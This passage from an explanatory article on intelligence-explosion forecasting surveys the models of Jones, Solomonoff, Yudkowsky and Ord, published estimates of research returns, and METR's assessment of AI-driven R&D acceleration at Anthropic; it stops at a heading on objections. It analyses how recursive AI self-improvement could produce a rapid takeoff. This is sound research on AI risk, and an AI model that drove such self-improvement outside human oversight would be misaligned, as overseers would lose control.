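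Whether the infinity matters also depends on how a forecaster defines an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. Chan and colleagues require only that years of progress happen in months, which could occur with *r* at or slightly below 1 if the first doubling were short enough.

### Solomonoff and Yudkowsky on faster computers

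In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), published ten years before Jones's law, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff wrote equations for a similar loop in which AI improves computer hardware. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and the total never exceeds four years. In Jones's terms, λ is 1, and β is 0 because the example assumes that faster computers never get harder to invent.

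In Solomonoff's model, the cost of computing halves every four years while the research community is its original size, and faster as machines enlarge the community. If a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human computer-science community, the equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth they take 21.5. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because cheaper computing makes up for much of the missing money.

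He thought such infinities usually meant that the equations had broken down, and used them only to support a milder forecast. He expected it to take about ten years to get from one machine with human-level problem-solving ability in several fields to enough machines to match all computer scientists. In the next 11 years or so, the combined community would grow at least a hundredfold, making the whole takeoff roughly two decades long.

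The most doubtful assumption is that β is zero, because chipmakers have needed exponentially more research hours to keep improving their products. If β were 0.5, each doubling in Ord's version would take about 71 percent as long as the last, and growth would become infinite after 6.8 years instead of 4. If β were 1, every doubling would take two years.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives a similar example in which doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, reaching infinity after 36 months. He doesn't trust the figure either, but he thinks the example hints at something important. Human engineers regularly doubled the power of chips while thinking at a constant speed, however hard chips were to improve. Engineers who thought much faster should do better, unless the work suddenly became far harder just as AI took over, which would be an odd coincidence.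 This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, though it barely applies to steps that faster thinking can't shorten, such as building a factory.

Yudkowsky calls the payoff from an AI's work on itself its "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He describes these returns with *k*, a term from nuclear physics for the number of neutrons that each neutron in a reactor goes on to produce. A *k* below 1 gives a "fizzle", slightly above 1 a steady "combustion" like ordinary economic growth, and far above 1 an explosion. His fizzle is more pessimistic than an *r* below 1 in Jones's equation, which allows growth to continue forever at a falling rate. In Yudkowsky's illustration, linear gains in performance take exponentially more computing, so repeated reinvestment soon stops adding anything.

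The reactor comparison also shows that the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes, which neither *k* nor *r* measures. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction was that slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

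### Why infinity requires ever shorter generations

In AI research the corresponding delay is the *generation time*, the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps build. The equations above leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately speeding up the search for the next. Ord shows that much of their explosive behaviour depends on this assumption.

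If an AI's ability *A* starts at 1 and improves continuously at a rate of $A^2$ per generation time, it becomes infinite after one generation time. If the AI improves in steps instead, each new system's ability equals the old ability plus its square, so the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, then about 3.3 million. Ability remains finite after any finite number of steps. If each generation takes six months, ability rises about 3.3 million-fold in two and a half years, and the doubling time falls to about 17 days by the last step.

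Infinity becomes possible again if the generations themselves get shorter. Ord's theorem states two conditions, both of which must hold:

1. The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
2. The gains from all those generations add up to more than any fixed amount.

If the first generation takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years. Ability then becomes infinite within that time, even if each generation adds only the same small amount. If the generations instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter, and so on, they still shrink towards zero, but their total time grows without limit. Ten years contain about 12,400 of them, the last of which take less than 45 minutes. Ability never becomes infinite in this case, however much each generation adds.

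Growth is usually faster than exponential but never infinite when the gains get larger but the generations can't keep getting shorter. Suppose an AI's ability rises by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, then 30 percent, and so on. After a year it has risen about 310-fold, compared with about threefold at a constant 10 percent a month. Someone who fitted the standard equation to those figures would find *r* above 1 and wrongly predict that ability would become infinite.

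This limits what measuring *r* over a few years can show. Values above 1 are evidence of acceleration, but whether growth becomes infinite depends on the entire future course of the process. Cunningham and colleagues add that the strength of the feedback can change as AI improves, so a burst of acceleration could later end.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion about delays from a separate model. The model has a "reproduction number", which is the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. For the fully automated case above, with ability measured as the logarithm of software efficiency, this number equals λ/β, the same as *r*. More researchers or chips speed up progress only to a point, because a gain must reach the next system before it can help build another. At best, the effect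 of a small improvement is multiplied by the reproduction number once per development cycle. If the number is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect grows by at most 20 percent every six months. Halving the cycle would raise the limit to 44 percent over the same period.

Burtsev also applies the threshold to companies that learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements. Together their number is 1.1, so progress across the pair amplifies itself even though neither could sustain it alone. An *r* estimated for one company could therefore be too low for the industry.

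### Ord's four phases

Generation times probably can't shrink to nothing. Ord notes that some feedback loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips. Designing a better way to pretrain a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but improvements of that kind would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. If each generation improves ability by a constant factor, and generation times fall to some minimum, he expects an explosion to go through four phases:

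1. Human researchers drive exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generations get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. Generations reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher, machine-speed rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose, as an invented example, that every generation doubles software efficiency, the first takes 12 months, and each one after that takes 30 percent less time than the last. With no minimum time per generation, the intervals add up to 40 months, at which point efficiency becomes infinite. If every generation takes at least a month, efficiency has instead risen about a thousandfold by month 40, and it reaches a millionfold about ten months later.

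The minimum generation time removes the infinity but delays the thousandfold gain by less than a month, because the early, slow generations take most of the time. Ord's correction is therefore a weak argument for a long takeoff. It matters most for very large gains, or if the minimum is close to what human researchers already achieve. With a minimum of six months in the same example, the thousandfold gain would take 68 months instead of 39. An early ceiling could also stop the process before the third phase had lasted long enough to matter.

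### More researchers or better ones

In the model *L* = *C* × *A*, a thousandfold rise in software efficiency produces a thousand times as many AI researchers, each no more able than before. Ord therefore calls the result a *labour explosion*. He thinks the model may be something like a lower bound on what could happen, since AI could also use its research to become more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that worked better than adding researchers.

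That holds only if the extra researchers achieve as much as the equation assumes. In Jones's equation, enough ordinary researchers can replace any brilliant one. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, whatever the problem. This is plausible for work that people can divide up, such as testing thousands of small changes to a training method, but much less plausible for a discovery like general relativity, where the difficulty was having the right idea.

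Solomonoff thought that making a machine *n* times as powerful would raise its scientific output by much more than a factor of *n*. In an afterthought to his paper, he wrote that it is better to have "two experts in the same head than two in the same room". Scientists have to put their ideas into words to share them, while the parts of a single large machine could exchange all their information in full detail.

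In Jones's equation this would mean a λ above 1, which the usual version rules out. If β is 1.25, a growing number of separate AI researchers with a λ of 1 gives an *r* of 0.8 and progress slows, while a single growing mind with a λ of 1.5 gives an *r* of 1.2 and progress accelerates. Solomonoff offered no measurements to support his view, but the example shows that whether progress slows or accelerates can depend on whether AI becomes more numerous or more intelligent.

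The equation also doesn't define the point at which the researchers become as good as Einstein. To estimate when that would happen, a forecaster must separately assume how much software efficiency has to improve to turn an ordinary AI researcher into an exceptional one.

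## Whether research on AI software pays back enough to keep accelerating

If AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed, progress accelerates only when the returns to software research, *r*, are above 1. Researchers estimate *r* from past progress by dividing one growth rate by another:

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of software efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research input}}$$

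If efficiency doubles every 9 months and research input doubles every 12, then in three years efficiency doubles four times and input three times, so *r* is 4/3, or about 1.33. *r* is defined using cumulative input, or all the research done so far. But if yearly input has grown exponentially for a long time, the cumulative total doubles at the same pace, so yearly figures can be used instead.

Researchers can't observe software efficiency or research input directly. They usually estimate efficiency from the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. For research input, they count staff, published papers or money.

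### Published estimates of *r*

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated *r* for computer chess in 2024. Three more sets of estimates followed in 2025. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, drew on several fields. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill used both vision and language models. Tadepalli compares these values with his own estimate from October 2026:

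| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | several fields, adjusted by judgment | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
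| Tadepalli, 2026 | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. Chess has the best data because Elo ratings track its progress year by year, but chess programs are the least like the systems that would automate AI research. The two vision estimates agree closely, but both concern the same narrow field, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

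### Eth and Davidson's argument

The case for an explosion in Eth and Davidson goes like this:

1. Training an AI takes far more compute than running one copy of it. In 2025, a company that could train a leading model could use the same chips to run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected many millions within a few years.
2. Once AI can do every task in software research, those copies will supply far more research labour than people do. Software efficiency, which they thought was doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two.
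3. Progress accelerates from there if *r* is above 1, and most historical estimates are.
4. Those estimates leave out some kinds of software progress, so the true *r* is probably higher, at about 1 to 4.
5. Compute was growing throughout the historical period. With compute fixed, *r* might be only 0.5 to 2.
6. At some physical limit *r* must fall to zero, but there is no good reason to think the limit is just above the level of human researchers.

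They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if people don't prevent it.

Step 2 may take longer than the number of copies suggests. The first AI able to do the research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people until the software became more efficient.

For step 3, Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate that *r* is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They also cite values of 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, they make a rough calculation. The typical algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer-science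 graduates grew by about 7 percent, which gives an *r* of 4. They warn readers to treat that figure with particular caution.

The adjustments in steps 4 and 5 are judgments rather than measurements. Eth and Davidson think *r* might double because improvements made after pretraining and methods that let a model think faster multiply the gains from better training. They think new abilities might double it again. Fixing the supply of compute then halves their range. Each adjustment is about as large as the distance between the historical estimates and the threshold, and the final range runs from half the threshold to twice it. Their argument shows that an explosion is possible but gives little reason to think it more likely than not.

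Software could still improve quickly for a year if *r* is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare that to the yearly progress of leading systems in 2025, counting both software and hardware. If *r* is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

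### Ho and Whitfill's objections

Ho and Whitfill produced the highest central value in the table. But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, they argue that both the data and the model behind such estimates are too weak to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

They measured research input for language models by counting papers on language processing. But language models also depend on ideas from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses residual connections, a technique that draws heavily on computer vision research. Counting every vision paper would include much irrelevant work. Another option is to count only the staff and compute of AI companies, but that would leave out academic research. Academic input probably grows more slowly than the companies' input, so including it would raise *r*.

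Figures that Tadepalli collects give values of *r* from 0.8 to 4.4 for the same rate of software progress, depending on which research input is counted. He estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The staff of leading AI companies grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year, which gives an *r* of 1.07. If compute for experiments counts as an input too, *r* falls to 0.8. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23 percent a year, and using that rate instead would raise *r* to 4.4.

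The data on efficiency are also sparse. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate over the whole period, so they had to assume steady progress, though reasoning models may have sped it up. The data cannot separate the effect of duplicated work (λ) from that of ideas getting harder to find (β), so the timing of an explosion is even more uncertain than *r* itself.

Ho and Whitfill's other objections are to Jones's equation. Economists developed it for whole economies, where research input and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the number of researchers could grow a thousandfold in a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do at the same time, so it predicts that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries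 depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill also doubt that having more researchers can make up for a lack of ability, since unlimited copies of GPT-2 would hardly change the world.

### Adding compute to the estimate

In an appendix, Ho and Whitfill make a rough correction for compute. They estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on compute and one third on people, and they use those shares to weight the two inputs. If AI multiplies the labour but compute stays fixed, *r* therefore falls to a third of its original value.

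Their figures give an *r* of about 0.96 before this correction when growth in OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022 is used instead of a count of papers. The next table shows how the correction changes the time needed for ten doublings of software efficiency, roughly a thousandfold gain. It assumes that AI does all the research, that the first doubling takes one month, and that λ is 1 before the correction.

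| Estimate | *r* | Ten doublings | *r* with fixed compute | Ten doublings with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, by papers | 1.89 | 3.5 months | 0.63 | 20 months |
| Computer vision, by papers | 1.26 | 5.7 months | 0.42 | 5 years |
| OpenAI, by staff and compute | 0.96 | 11 months | 0.32 | 18 years |

The three estimates differ by only about eight months without the correction, but with it, one implies a takeoff of under two years and another almost two decades.

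Even this correction assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing compute. If researchers need more compute for every further advance, no value of *r* produces an explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) gives two necessary conditions for an explosion. Labour and compute must be easy to substitute for each other, and AI must improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find.

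Ho and Whitfill think experiments would help more than further statistical work on the same data. They propose three kinds:

- Researchers could vary the training data and the algorithms separately to find out how much each contributed to past progress.
- A funder could give researchers compute budgets chosen at random and see how many useful ideas each group produced.
- Researchers could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

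In 2026, Patel and Han compared old and new pretraining data in an experiment close to the first proposal, and found that data contributed more than model design. Ho and Whitfill say such a result could make them think an explosion less likely, though an AI might also learn to produce better data. The third experiment is the hardest to do because only a few companies have enough compute to test an idea at the largest scale.

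### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli changes the model instead. He also doubts that numbers can replace ability, so he divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do at first. AI then improves in *capability*, the share of these tasks it can do, and in *efficiency*, the amount of work it gets from each unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

The tasks complement one another, so a surplus of one kind of work only partly makes up for a shortage of another. The table below applies his formula for total research output, using his central assumption about how well tasks substitute for each other. It shows output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone, and AI labour as a multiple of the human staff.

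| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to staff | AI labour 10 times staff | AI labour 100 times staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 68 | 366 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | about 134,000 |

In the top row, people still have to do half of the tasks, so even unlimited AI labour raises output less than sixfold. In the first column of results, the chips supply only as much labour as the staff. Giving AI more tasks spreads that labour more thinly, so output never goes above 2, however many tasks AI can do.

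An explosion therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and each has its own version of *r*. Efficiency returns are the *r* of earlier estimates, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the limit in the last column doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If either value is below 1, progress eventually slows, even if the other is very high.

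Eth and Davidson assume that AI has already taken over all the research. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough.

### Estimating capability and efficiency returns

No one has published a complete list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and estimates how working hours are divided among tasks of different lengths. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. If people were doing half of all research work, one doubling would cut their share to about 20 percent, and a second would cut it to about 8 percent.

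The calculation has six inputs:

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 2.5 times a year | 1.5–7.5 |
| Growth in research staff | 2.4 times a year | 1.9–3.2 |
| Growth in the time horizon | 6.9 times a year | 4.8–10.6 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| How quickly work thins out among longer tasks (*k*) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| How easily tasks substitute for each other (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

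The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. The fall in the price of running AI models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, has half the weight. The other half is split equally among the compute needed to train language models, the compute needed to train image classifiers, and the part of algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on scale.

Efficiency returns are the ratio of the first two growth rates, in logarithms:

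$$r_E = \frac{\ln 2.51}{\ln 2.36} = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

Capability returns use the other inputs too:

$$r_C = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times \ln 6.9}{(1 - 0.61) \times 0.86} \approx 3.5$$

The numerator is the rate at which better software shrinks the share of research that still needs people. The denominator is the growth in research staff, adjusted down because research tasks are complements and a smaller human share raises the limit on output more than proportionately. Tadepalli's unrounded result is 3.45.

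Both conditions hold at the central values. To see how robust this is, he drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from their ranges:

| | Central estimate | Median of the draws | 95% of the draws | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent.

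The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The data are also too noisy for a precise probability, and they describe past AI development. The two growth rates that determine efficiency returns cover different periods. He measures staff growth mostly from late 2022, but the fall in running costs only from April 2024 to November 2025.

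The model also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which is one of the main things that could prevent an explosion. On the other hand, if AI became much better than people at choosing what to research, the model would count this only as higher efficiency on that task. Forecasters who expect AI to develop superhuman judgment about research would say the model misses the main cause of an explosion.

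### Why efficiency is usually the tighter limit

In 80 percent of the draws, research had lower returns in AI efficiency than in raising the limit set by human-only tasks. At the central values, each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain progress. Each doubling of research input also raises the limit about elevenfold.

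The gap is large because time horizons have grown much faster than efficiency and handing tasks to AI frees people to focus on the rest. With the other inputs at their central values, the capability condition would fail only if the time horizon took more than about 15 months to double. METR has measured a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, so the condition would still hold if horizons on real research grew much more slowly than that.

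The value of *k* is less certain, since Tadepalli estimated it from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. But capability returns would still be about 1.4 if *k* were at the bottom of its range, or if σ were zero, meaning that tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all. Either change alone would have that effect, but together they would lower capability returns to about 0.5. The condition fails mainly when several pessimistic inputs coincide, which is why it fails in only 15 percent of the draws.

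Efficiency returns have hardly any margin, since they would fall below 1 if they were about 7 percent lower. The estimate is about 1.36 when it uses only the fall in running costs, and about 0.1 when it uses only the part of algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on scale. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

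### Garicano and Imas on the rising cost of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). As Smith summarises their argument in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Garicano and Imas also estimated an economic model of AI improving itself and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

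An explosion is still possible even if ideas get harder to find and costs rise. If *r* is 2, every doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much research as the one before. Progress on fixed chips slows down only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last. Smith says the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

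An industry can need many more researchers to keep progressing while its returns to research, *r*, stay far above 1. Computer chips are an example. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet Eth and Davidson report that Davidson has estimated an *r* of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though they think both figures may be somewhat too high.

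Estimates of research productivity also depend on whether they count spending or staff. AI companies spend most of their research money on compute, which has grown faster than staff, so for the same progress, research looks less productive per dollar than per researcher. Spending is the better measure if fixed compute would hold back AI systems doing the research, while staff is better if those systems can find good algorithms without many more experiments.

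### From human-led to machine-led research

All these values of *r* come from research that people led. Eth and Davidson assume that the same equation holds when AI does all the research, which can't be tested with the historical data.

Part of the assumption is that an extra AI researcher contributes as much as an extra employee once did. It might contribute more if, as Eth and Davidson suggest, plentiful AI labour could find errors before an experiment runs, stop it once the important results are in, and compare its results with those of every other experiment. But it might contribute less if the number of AI researchers grows too quickly for them to divide the work. The staff of AI companies has a little more than doubled each year, while automation could multiply research labour a thousandfold within months. There is no record of how research responds to such a sudden increase.

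The assumption may already distort the most recent estimates. Tadepalli measures research input by the number of human staff because AI did only a small share of the research in the years he studied. If AI was nevertheless adding a growing amount of labour, total input grew faster than staff did, and the true *r* is lower than his estimate. For example, if AI raised effective research labour per employee by 10 percent a year, the estimate of efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.96, below the threshold. Staff growth becomes a less reliable basis for estimating *r* as AI speeds up research more.

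## How much AI speeds up AI research now

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research at one company, Anthropic, range from about 1.5 times to 12 times, mostly because people measure different things. AI can write nearly all of a company's code without making its researchers many times as productive, because they also choose experiments, wait for them to run and work out what the results mean. Even if researchers get much more work done, research may not speed up by as much, because experiments still need chips. And faster research only partly determines how fast new models improve, because their ability also depends on the compute used to train them.

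| What is measured | Figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | over 80% of merged code, May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2025 level | Anthropic |
| Output per researcher | about 12 times, October 2026 | Anthropic's staff, estimating their own gain |
| Speed of research | at least 1.5 times, September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Growth of capability | 1.9 times the earlier rate, October 2026 | METR, from Anthropic's data |

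Forecasting a takeoff requires estimating the *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. Nobody can observe it directly, because every leading company now uses AI in its research.

### Code and output per researcher

Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code into the company's working software per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Claude writes most of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

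Tom's Hardware also reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. It also gives results from an internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. No outsider has audited these figures, which came out days after Anthropic filed to go public.

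Controlled experiments have found much smaller gains, though with older AI. METR timed experienced open-source programmers on real tasks with and without AI. In early 2025 the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In February 2026 METR (2026) reported on a later round:

| Programmers and period | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
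| Some of the same people, later study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Newly recruited programmers, later study | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero. The people and tasks with the most to gain from AI may have dropped out of the experiment, so METR still thinks AI probably sped these programmers up, though it couldn't say by how much.

Staff at Anthropic report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That is twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor, according to Infobae's *Anthropic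 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Even a careful estimate of how much AI speeds up a person's work can mislead about how much value it adds. METR (2026) distinguished the two in a survey of AI use published in May. Suppose an engineer asks Claude for twenty charts in an afternoon, when without AI she would have made only the two she needed. She has worked ten times as fast, but the other eighteen charts may be worth very little. METR thinks speed estimates probably overstate value for this reason, though such estimates also miss cases where AI makes more valuable work possible.

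After an earlier report of a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, the safety research group Redwood Research proposed a stricter way to interpret such claims. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a hypothetical trade in which Anthropic gives up all AI assistance and, in return, every technical employee does four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. If AI really made staff four times as productive, the company wouldn't care whether it made the trade. The author considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much.

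### From faster researchers to faster research

Anthropic also tracks AI's share of its research. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research, up from under 1 percent in February, though Anthropic's own models made those ratings. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. Naam points out that on Anthropic's graph Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of tasks but completed none autonomously.

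These shares give a rough idea of the possible speedup. Suppose they are shares of working time, and that Claude does its 26 percent instantly while people do everything else at their old speed. The research would then take 74 percent as long, or go 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would also have to make the 64 percent of work it collaborates on about 1.6 times as fast. That seems plausible, so Claude could be doubling the speed of research even though it leads only about a quarter of the work.

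Compute for experiments explains much of the remaining gap between a researcher's speed and the company's. In their correction for fixed compute, Ho and Whitfill gave labour one third of the weight in research and compute two thirds. If those weights are right and compute for experiments stays the same, multiplying labour by 12 makes research only about 2.3 times as fast (the cube root of 12). The staff's estimate of 12 could therefore be correct even if the company advances about twice as fast.

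OpenAI's figures show why people still have to supervise the work. Naam reports that in the first seven months of 2026, its models completed 86 percent of the research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes without needing help. If a project consisted of ten such tasks and failures were independent, a model would complete all ten without help only 22 percent of the time.

But AI that rarely succeeds unassisted could still speed up research a lot. A researcher who can check a result in one minute saves time with a model that fails at one short task in seven. OpenAI's data is therefore better evidence of how far AI is from doing research alone than of how much it helps people now.

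### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

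Anthropic gave METR most of the data it asked for, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, the history of improvements in algorithmic efficiency, what Anthropic spent on running AI agents, and which employees had contributed to which advances. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

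METR measured capability with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this version probably draws on a larger set of benchmarks than the original, many of them internal. METR found that Anthropic's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a year at the later rate brings about as much progress as two years at the earlier one.

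Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, the safety document released with the model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR suggests this result may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. After weighing all its evidence, METR settled on an acceleration of about two times for well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3.

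### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR had Anthropic's compute records and says it is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster at about the time the models' scores did. Faster growth in compute could have sped up the models' improvement without any help from AI. Steady growth can't explain the change, because it was already part of the pace before October 2025.

Other possible explanations for the acceleration include more staff, more compute for experiments, better data and new training methods. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but it calls this judgment substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

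We can turn these numbers into a rough progress multiplier by assuming that half of Anthropic's earlier pace came from compute and half from better software, as estimates for the industry suggest, and that compute's contribution hasn't changed.

| Source of progress | Before October 2025 | Now | Now, without AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training compute | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Better software | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.68 |
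| Total | 1 | 1.9 | 1.18 |

The pace has risen by 0.9, and AI's 80 percent share of that rise is 0.72. Without AI's help, Anthropic's pace would be 1.18 (1.9 minus 0.72), so AI makes capability grow about 1.6 times as fast as it otherwise would (1.9 divided by 1.18). The speedup in software research is larger, about 2.1 times (1.4 divided by 0.68), because this calculation assumes AI doesn't affect compute's share of the progress.

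The result depends heavily on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. If the share were only 20 percent, the last column of the software row would be 1.22 and the multiplier would be about 1.15.

Anthropic's statements had been more cautious. Its public risk report in August described a significant speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to Mowshowitz, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a factor of at least 1.5.

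METR said the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

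The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the error in any of these estimates. It matters for Anthropic's safety commitments, which use a threshold, but it hardly affects an estimate of how long a takeoff would take.

### Objections to METR's estimate

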